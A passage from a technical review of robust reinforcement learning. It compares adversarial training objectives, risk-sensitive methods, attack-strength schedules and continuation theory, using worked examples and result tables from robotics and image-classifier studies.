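This goal can reward the agent for getting worse. If the agent started driving badly in light traffic, earning 30 instead of 90, the adversary's score there would rise to 35 and it would switch to light traffic. The agent's training return would then rise from 20 to 30, even though it was driving worse. A worst-case adversary doesn't create this incentive, because it always picks the environment with the lowest return.

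In this Stackelberg game, the agent moves first and the adversary responds. The order can affect the score. If neither side in the leaning example could randomise, the robot would score 0 by moving first and 1 by moving second, so there would be no saddle point. Huang and colleagues argue that neural networks can produce a similar gap. They also argue that having the agent move first matches how people use agents, since they choose a policy before knowing what it will face.

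The leader uses the full gradient, including the term for the follower's response that BAR-PPO leaves out. With $r(\theta)$ for that response and $g$ for the adversary's score, the extra term depends on

$$ \frac{dr}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\theta\,\partial\psi}\left(-\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\psi^2}\right)^{-1}$$

The method estimates the matrix of second derivatives from sampled episodes and adds a small constant to make it invertible. The matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a policy with 10,000 parameters needs a matrix with 100 million entries.

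A leader-follower game is a bilevel problem, so RRL-Stack and BARPO have the same outer form. Unlike BARPO's adversary, RRL-Stack's takes reward into account and changes the environment. The proof that all members of BARPO's family share a best policy therefore does not cover RRL-Stack. RRL-Stack anticipates the adversary's reply, which makes its gradient more accurate than BAR-PPO's but also lets training exploit the incentive to drive badly in light traffic.

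Huang and colleagues tested the method on a car merging onto a highway, where the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. The zero-sum adversary learned to block the lane after about 20 iterations, and the agent then learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With $w = 0.5$, the agent learned to merge and move directly into the far lane, and it did much better across a range of aggressiveness levels. This comparison changed both the adversary's goal and the learning algorithm. A second task, landing a spacecraft with delayed controls, helps separate their effects. With $w$ fixed at 0.5, the leader's gradient gave steadier training than two simpler algorithms.

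In the landing task, the useful range of $w$ was narrow. Agents trained with $w = 0.4$ or 0.5 were robust to delays, but those trained with 0.6 were too conservative and those trained with 0 were not robust. A rule that automatically adjusts $w$ using the gradients of the adversary's two goals did about as well as the best fixed values.

RRL-Stack's final objective is permanently softened unless $w = 1$. With automatic adjustment, nobody sets the degree of softening in advance.

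### Averaging over worst and milder cases

Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Task Sequence* (2023), a different group from BARPO's authors, replace the minimum over environments with an average:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P} J(\pi,P) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[J(\pi,P)]$$

Here $P$ is a version of the dynamics within a set distance of the original. Switching from the average to the worst-case objective can change which policy is best. For example, a policy that earns 100, 100 and 10 in three environments has a higher average return than one that earns 60 in each, but a lower worst-case return.

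Their method, DRRL, then chooses tasks of suitable difficulty in each round:

1. It samples 250 variants of the simulator and scores each by how much the agent's return on it has recently improved. A rise from 100 to 130 scores 0.30, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,050 scores 0.05.
2. A genetic algorithm keeps the 50 best, combines their settings and randomly alters some of them to produce new tasks.
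3. It discards tasks on which the agent earns far more or far less than its current average. If that average is 2,000 and the limits are 70% and 130%, it keeps tasks with returns between 1,400 and 2,600.
4. The agent trains on the remaining tasks, and the limits move with its new average.

The next table gives returns with no disturbance, against a trained adversary that applies forces, and under changed mass and friction. Domain randomisation trains the agent on randomly chosen variants of the environment.

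| Training method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 3118 / 568 / 1789 | 5001 / 4541 / 4768 | 2666 / 2121 / 2609 |
| RARL | 2914 / 603 / 1332 | 4428 / 4249 / 3877 | 3171 / 2702 / 2808 |
| Domain randomisation | 2139 / 310 / 1681 | 4714 / 4283 / 4579 | 3150 / 2826 / 2995 |
| DRRL | 3113 / 1503 / 2190 | 5404 / 4889 / 5061 | 3553 / 3550 / 3414 |

DRRL did best in every comparison except Hopper without disturbance, where it was almost level with ordinary training. DRRL and domain randomisation both train on a mixture of environments, so DRRL's lead suggests that choosing tasks well matters. But DRRL's policy also receives the previous state and action, which help it infer hidden properties such as friction. Removing this input lowered returns in a car-racing test, but the robot experiments do not show how much it contributed to their results. RARL scored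 lower than ordinary training on HalfCheetah in all three conditions, whereas Pinto and colleagues found that it scored higher without disturbance.

DRRL never returns to the worst-case objective. Its average also covers the tasks the algorithm happened to generate, so two runs can optimise different averages.

### Adjusting how much of the action the adversary controls

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, start from the blended action $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$ of Tessler and colleagues. Their method, A2P, changes the adversary's share $\alpha$ during training instead of fixing it. It measures the distance $d$ between the agent's action and the adversary's, and compares it with a moving average $\bar d$ of past distances:

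$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + c\,\operatorname{sgn}(\bar d - d)\,\sigma(|\bar d - d|), \qquad \bar d \leftarrow \beta\bar d + (1-\beta)d$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $c = 0.01$, $\bar d = 1$ and $d = 0.6$. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\alpha$ rises to about 0.106. The printed formula therefore strengthens the adversary when the adversary's action is unusually close to the agent's, although the text describes weakening it in that case. Neither version measures whether the agent can cope, because the rule does not use the return.

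On four MuJoCo tasks, A2P nearly matched the natural return of ordinary SAC in most cases. It also did better than both SAC and a fixed share when Liu and colleagues varied the robot's mass and friction together, in 121 combinations per task. Choosing $\alpha$ at random in each round produced less robust agents.

One of their tests casts doubt on whether the adaptation was responsible. They varied $\beta$ on Hopper and got the best results at 0.5, with a return of 3043 without an attack and 2621 under an attack on observations. At $\beta = 1$, the moving average stays at its starting value of 0, so every new distance exceeds it and the rule as printed drives $\alpha$ down to 0. The agent should then be training with almost no adversary, yet its returns were 2972 without the attack and 2566 with it, both within 3% of the best setting.

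A2P does not set a final adversary strength, so its objective at the end of training is whatever blend the rule has reached, which may not be the original robust objective.

### From average return to the worst episodes

Training an agent on its own worst episodes can also make it more cautious, without a separate adversary. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_p$, the average return over the worst fraction $p$ of episodes. At $p = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

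In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved that $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}$ equals the agent's expected return under the worst-case adversary with budget $\eta$. The adversary may multiply the probability of each transition, but the product of its multipliers along any sequence of states cannot exceed $\eta$.

For example, suppose an episode earns 10 with probability 0.95 and has an accident, earning −90, with probability 0.05. The worst 10% of episodes are half accidents and half normal, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is −40. An adversary with $\eta = 10$ can raise the chance of an accident from 0.05 to 0.5, which also gives an average of −40. Lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.05 is therefore the same as raising this adversary's budget from 1 to 20. The adversary has to spread that budget over the whole episode, so with $\eta = 20$ it can double the probability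 of a bad transition four times in a row but not five.

Pinto and colleagues used the same measure to motivate RARL, arguing that a stronger push makes the agent train on a lower percentile of returns. The equivalence does not strictly cover RARL, because a push can cause events that would otherwise never happen. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) adds risk sensitivity to the same zero-sum game.

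Training on the worst episodes from the start can fail because the agent never learns from its successes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a maze with a short path and a long one. A guard watches the short path in 20% of episodes and deducts 32 points on average, so the long path has the better $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$. During standard training, the agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst episodes all earned exactly −32 because the agent wandered without reaching the goal. Since their returns were identical, the gradient was zero.

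Larger batches don't solve the problem. If a fraction $b > p$ of episodes tie for the lowest return, the chance of escaping within $n$ training steps is at most $n e^{-2N(b-p)^2}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes per step. With a quarter of episodes tied, $p = 0.05$ and $N = 400$, the chance is below one in ten million after a million steps. The agent is stuck on a plateau, whereas ARPO gets stuck at a local maximum in the two-state problem.

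Greenberg and colleagues therefore lower the risk level gradually. At step $m$ of $M$, the fraction of episodes used is

$$p_m = \max\left(p,\; 1 - (1-p)\frac{m}{0.8M}\right)$$

In the maze, with $M = 250$ and $p = 0.05$, the agent learns from all episodes at first, from the worst 52.5% at step 100, and from the worst 5% from step 200 onwards.

The schedule failed on its own. The agent now saw the successful episodes, but early training favoured the short path, which has the better average, and the agent never switched to the long one. Starting from an ordinary trained agent had the same result. The full method, CeSoR, also makes dangerous conditions more common in training, for example by having the guard appear more often, and reweights the episodes to correct for this. With this sampling but no schedule, the agent still did not see the successful episodes. It learned the long path only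 when the two were combined.

When the agent had to follow an erratic driver closely without crashing, CeSoR's average cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than that of the baselines. It also avoided the rare accidents that ordinary training allowed. CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions, such as how often the other driver brakes hard. It ends training on the original risk-averse objective, because $p_m$ stays at its target for the last fifth of training.

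## Does the order from weak to strong matter, or only the total exposure to attack?

A rising schedule might help because early weak attacks lead the agent to a better region, where it can stay as the attacks get stronger. Or it might help only because it lowers the average attack strength. Most of the experiments so far, including those on BARPO and BCL, can't distinguish between these explanations.

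A clean test would give several agents the same total exposure and the same final strength, and change only the order. With four equal stages, it could look like this:

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Falling, then full | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Constant, then full | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
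| Full throughout | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If the agent trained with rising attack strength beats the next two, the order matters. If the first three agents do equally well and all beat the last, reducing total exposure to attack is enough.

### A robot study that matched average exposure

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) ran the closest test in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, simulating motor faults on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each agent first learned from a fixed dataset of expert behaviour for 5 million steps, then trained in a simulator where an adversary changed some of its actions.

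The adversary raises or lowers each motor command by up to 30% (50% on Ant), so a command of 0.5 on Hopper could become anything from 0.35 to 0.65. The scaling factors stay the same for a whole episode, and the adversary applies them at each step with probability $q$. Before this second phase, Ayabe and colleagues searched for factors that harm the pretrained policy.

They compared three rules for $q$. The fixed rule used 0.5 on Hopper and 0.1 on the other robots. The linear rule raised $q$ by a constant amount at each update. The adaptive rule was

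$$q \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(q + \eta(\bar R_n - \bar R_{n-1}),\,0,\,1\big), \qquad \bar R_n = 0.9R_n + 0.1\bar R_{n-1}$$

Here $R_n$ is the agent's average score in a periodic test at the current $q$, and $\eta$ is 1.0 on Hopper, 0.7 on HalfCheetah and 0.3 on Ant. Suppose a score of 1 means expert level, the smoothed score was 0.60, and the agent now scores 0.70. The smoothed score rises to 0.69, so on Hopper $q$ rises by 0.09. When the smoothed score falls, $q$ falls too.

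Summing these changes cancels every score except the first and last, so $q$ equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the total improvement, unless it has hit 0 or 1 along the way. The attack probability therefore follows the agent's current performance and stops rising when the agent stops improving.

To compare the two schedules, Ayabe and colleagues set the linear schedule's maximum $q$ so that both had the same average $q$ over training. Each cell below gives three scores, for normal conditions, random perturbations and adversarial perturbations. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The perturbed tests use $q = 1$, and the fine-tuned scores are averages over five training runs.

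| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 111.1 / 62.9 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 75.0 / 12.1 | 119.9 / 86.6 / −21.0 |
| Fixed, 1M steps | 84.3 / 89.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 73.8 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 99.6 / 91.6 |
| Linear, 1M | 95.1 / 71.4 / 30.7 | 91.7 / 74.8 / 58.7 | 125.0 / 91.9 / 84.6 |
| Linear, 2M | 86.8 / 76.2 / 85.2 | 91.9 / 78.0 / 72.4 | 130.5 / 90.3 / 104.2 |
| Linear, 3M | 76.5 / 85.6 / 79.1 | 88.7 / 74.0 / 76.4 | 123.7 / 98.8 / 117.7 |
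| Adaptive, 1M | 100.2 / 92.5 / 87.9 | 89.0 / 70.9 / 63.4 | 124.8 / 95.5 / 98.2 |
| Adaptive, 2M | 75.0 / 74.2 / 88.2 | 93.8 / 79.0 / 69.2 | 131.0 / 97.3 / 115.7 |
| Adaptive, 3M | 97.5 / 93.8 / 81.5 | 93.0 / 76.6 / 75.1 | 130.8 / 110.1 / 118.5 |

After 3 million steps, the adaptive agents scored higher than the linear ones under normal conditions, by 21.0 points on Hopper, 4.3 on HalfCheetah and 7.1 on Ant. Under adversarial perturbations, their scores differed by at most 2.4 points on any robot. The adaptive rule therefore limited the loss of normal performance while giving up almost no robustness. The Hopper result is uncertain, though, because the adaptive agents' normal score on that robot fell from 100.2 to 75.0 and then rose to 97.5.

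So the timing of attacks can matter even when average exposure is equal. But this doesn't show that weak-to-strong is the best order, because the schedules also differed in their final strength. A linear schedule that starts at zero ends at twice its average, while the adaptive one can level off or fall. The normal scores suggest that final strength caused the difference. At 2 million steps, the linear agents were ahead of the adaptive agents on Hopper and less than 2 points behind on the other two robots. Their scores then fell relative to the adaptive agents' on all three robots in the last million steps, when the linear schedule's attacks were most frequent.

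Ayabe and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Their algorithm learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. As the linear schedule raises $q$, perturbed experience fills the buffer and the agent gets less practice under normal conditions. In a separate test, raising the linear schedule's maximum improved adversarial scores and lowered normal ones.

The results at 1 million steps are weaker evidence about order. A linear schedule that starts at zero delivers only a ninth of its total exposure in the first third of training, so the linear agent may have scored 30.7 on Hopper simply because it had faced few attacks. The fixed agents trained for only 1 million steps, and nobody matched their exposure to the other agents'.

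The paper also gives a condition for raising $q$ safely. If return changes by at most $L$ per unit of $q$, and the last update improved the policy by $\Delta J$ at the current $q$, then changing $q$ by up to $\Delta J/L$ leaves the expected return no lower than before the update. With $L = 100$ and an improvement of 4 points, $q$ can rise by up to 0.04. The adaptive rule loosely follows this condition but doesn't enforce it, since nobody measures $L$. The condition covers only the return at the current $q$, so normal performance could still fall.

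The adaptive rule did not always protect normal performance. With a different pair of learning algorithms, the Hopper agent's normal score fell from 107.6 to 73.6 while its adversarial score rose from 15.8 to 66.9. The robustness was also partly specific to the attack. On Ant, the adaptive agent scored 49.6 under an attack that chose new scaling factors at every step, while the pretrained agent scored 72.1. Both attacks targeted the pretrained policy, so neither measures the worst case for the finished agents.

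### Following a solution as the problem gets harder

Numerical analysts have a precise version of the idea that an easy start can lead to a better end. A continuation method solves an easy problem, changes the problem slightly, and uses the old solution as the starting point for the new one. *Continuation methods for higher-order topology optimization* (2026) describes one way to do this for an equation $F(x) = 0$. From any starting point $x_0$, the method solves

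$$F(x) - (1-t)F(x_0) = 0$$

while $t$ rises from 0 to 1. At $t = 0$ the starting point is already a solution, and at $t = 1$ the equation is the original one. In adversarial training, $x$ would be the policy's weights, $t$ the attack strength, and the equation would require the gradient of the return to be zero.

The method can follow a solution as long as the matrix of derivatives with respect to $x$ is invertible, because, as *Mixed-Integer Path-Stable Optimisation, with Applications in Model-Predictive Control of Water Systems* (2020) explains, there is then exactly one path nearby. Where the matrix is not invertible, the path may turn back, end or split. For a local maximum, the matrix describes the curvature of the peak, so it stops being invertible when the peak becomes flat in some direction.

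Take a policy with one weight $x$ and attack strength $h$, whose return is

$$J_h(x) = -\tfrac14x^4 + \tfrac12x^2 - hx$$

With no attack there are two equally high peaks, at −1 and 1. Suppose training finds the one at 1. As $h$ rises to 0.2, this peak moves to 0.88, and a method that takes small steps follows it. The return there is only 0.06, compared with 0.46 at the other peak, but the agent would have to go downhill before it could climb to the better peak. At $h \approx 0.385$ the peak the agent is on disappears, and the agent moves left until it reaches the better one. Losing a peak helps in this case, but in another problem it could send the agent somewhere worse.

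Real continuation methods can get stuck on a worse branch in the same way. In a path-planning example from *A decentralized algorithm for control of autonomous agents coupled by feasibility constraints* (2017), an obstacle splits the best route in two, and the method keeps following the route that was best at the moment of the split. New solutions can also appear partway through the continuation, as *A path following algorithm for the graph matching problem* (2008) describes.

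If no permitted perturbation changes the best action, the ordinary optimal policy remains optimal at every strength, so an agent that has already found it can keep it and should avoid these difficulties. An agent that has not found it before the attacks become strong may get stuck with a worse policy. In the two-state problem, the poor policy "always $a_2$" becomes a local maximum once the adversary can swap the states on more than about 12% of steps, and an agent still following it at that point will not leave it.

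An agent that has found an optimal policy can also fail to stay optimal as attacks get stronger. Without attacks, many policies may earn the same maximum return and differ only in how they respond to observations that never occur. The return is flat between these policies, so the matrix is not invertible, and continuation theory can't be used to predict which policy the agent will have when attacks start to expose the fragile ones. The strongest attack can also change abruptly as the policy changes, which violates the theory's smoothness assumption.

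Continuation methods are guaranteed to reach the global optimum only under strong conditions. The guarantee in *Continuation method for PDE-constrained global optimization* (2018) requires an easy starting problem and a path that never splits. In *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) prove convergence for a special family of functions and note that very little theory exists beyond such cases. Neither result covers neural policies under attack.

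### A stronger guarantee for attacks on the dynamics

When the adversary changes the dynamics, gradient training can provably reach the best robust policy, at least in small problems. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2022) proves this for robust Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The proof assumes that the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the worst transition probabilities for each state without affecting its options in other states.

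Their algorithm, DRPG, has two loops. The inner loop finds an adversary whose harm is within a tolerance $\epsilon_t$ of the worst possible, and the outer loop takes one gradient step on the policy against it. The tolerance must shrink at least as fast as

$$\epsilon_{t+1} \le \gamma\,\epsilon_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a tolerance of 10 falls to about 1 after 22 updates and 0.1 after 44. The proof relies on gradient dominance, which means that a policy's distance from the best robust return is at most a constant times the size of a smoothed gradient. A policy where that gradient is close to zero must be close to the best one, so there are no poor stationary policies where training could get stuck.

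This doesn't contradict the trap in the two-state problem. An adversary that changes the dynamics still lets the agent choose its action separately in each true state, but one that swaps observations can make the agent act in one state as it would in another.

DRPG's adversary gets more skilled during training, which resembles a weak-to-strong curriculum, but the early weakness only saves computation. The theorem requires an accurate adversary by the end of training. An exact adversary, with $\epsilon_t = 0$ from the first update, also satisfies the theorem's condition, so the same proof covers training at full strength throughout.

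The number of policy updates needed to guarantee a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best also grows quickly, as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so halving the error could take 16 times as many. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also counts the inner steps in its own version of the method and gets $\varepsilon^{-8}$, so halving the error could take 256 times as many steps. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the guarantee to softmax policies, which turn arbitrary scores into action probabilities, but not to deep networks in general.

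It is less clear what happens without rectangularity. Wang and colleagues say their policy updates still converge if the inner loop is accurate enough, although finding the worst case can be computationally intractable in this setting. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) instead says that the guarantees it reviews depend on a robust version of Bellman's principle, which fails without rectangularity.

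### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Researchers strengthened attacks during the training of image classifiers before applying the idea to robust reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) started with weak attacks and gave the attacker more gradient steps once the classifier could resist them.

More steps don't always produce a stronger attack, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured attack quality directly. For an image $x^0$, an attacked version $x$ and a loss gradient $g$, their measure is

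$$c(x) = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x - x^0,\, g\rangle$$

It subtracts the harm the attack achieves from the most harm the budget allows, both judged by the current gradient. With two pixels, a budget of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a gradient of $g = (3,-1)$, changing only the first pixel by 0.1 gives $c = 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$. Changing the second by −0.1 as well gives zero, the best possible value. The schedule lowers the permitted $c$ from 0.5 to 0 over the first 100 of 120 passes through the data, while the perturbation budget stays the same.

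Using a one-step attack for the first 20 passes also made the final classifier more robust, which is some evidence that weaker training attacks don't just trade robustness for ordinary accuracy. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because no classifier was trained on the weak attacks later. The paper's convergence theorem doesn't explain the benefit, because its bound, which has the same form as the one Li and colleagues later proved for ARPO, only gets tighter when the attacker is more accurate.

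*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces friendly adversarial training, which needs no preset schedule for attack strength. It stops each attack when the classifier makes a mistake, or a few steps later. As the classifier improves, the attacker needs more steps to fool it, so the attacks get stronger. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for similar large networks.

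| Training attack | No attack | 20-step gradient attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength throughout | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| More steps over time | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Better attack quality over time | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly, budget 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, budget 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, friendly training gained 2 points of ordinary accuracy and kept about the same robustness. But its attacks stop early even at the end of training, so the gain could come from a permanently weaker adversary.

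Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, examined why strong attacks make training difficult. With large attack budgets, classifiers had small gradients early on and stayed near their starting point. Late in training, their gradients stayed large and they reached sharper solutions. Paths between two adversarially trained networks also crossed worse regions than paths between ordinarily trained ones, which resembles the traps that Li and colleagues describe for ARPO.

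One of their examples has a single weight $\theta$, an input of 1 and the loss $\ln(1+e^{\theta x})$. Training should make $\theta$ negative. With a budget of 0.6, the slope of the worst-case loss at zero is 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, so training passes through zero and continues. With a budget of 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so training stops at zero, where the classifier ignores its input. No schedule that ends at 1.2 would help, because zero is the best solution at that budget.

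In larger networks, raising the budget gradually did help. On CIFAR-10, a linear ramp cut one network's ordinary error from 28.3% with a constant budget to 23.6%, but its error under a strong attack fell only from 58.2% to 57.7%. In another network, ordinary error barely changed and error under attack fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Both schedules ended at the same budget, but the ramp involved less total exposure to attack.

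### What later work found

Much of the apparent benefit of moving from weak to strong attacks may have come from less overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that classifiers often become less robust on new images late in training, even as they improve on the training images. Stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right time matched almost all the recent gains from newer methods. A schedule's order should therefore be credited only if the schedule outperforms a constant-strength run that was also stopped at the right time.

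Research on hard training examples also supports gentler attacks. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain models generalise worse when trained on hard examples, and that the gap grows with the attack budget. *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Shi and Liu, 2024) derives error bounds intended to explain why a weak-to-strong order helps.

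Most direct tests of order have used ordinary training images, without attacks. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compared easy-first, hard-first and random orders over thousands of runs. On standard benchmarks, random order did as well as the others or better, so any benefit seemed to come from gradually enlarging the training set. Easy-first order helped, though, when training time was short or the data were noisy. *Statistical Measures For Defining Curriculum Scoring Function* (2021) found that order mattered even when each pass used the same examples. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) found that either easy-first or hard-first order can work better, depending on the settings.

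These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. A classifier trains on the same images however badly it performs, but an agent's behaviour determines its data. If strong attacks make a robot fall after two steps, it never practises walking, so starting with weak attacks could matter much more. But an agent in a simulator can keep generating new experience, so it may gain less from a schedule that mainly prevents overfitting to a fixed dataset. The effects of attacks on an agent can also build up over hundreds of steps, whereas an attack on a classifier affects one image at a time.
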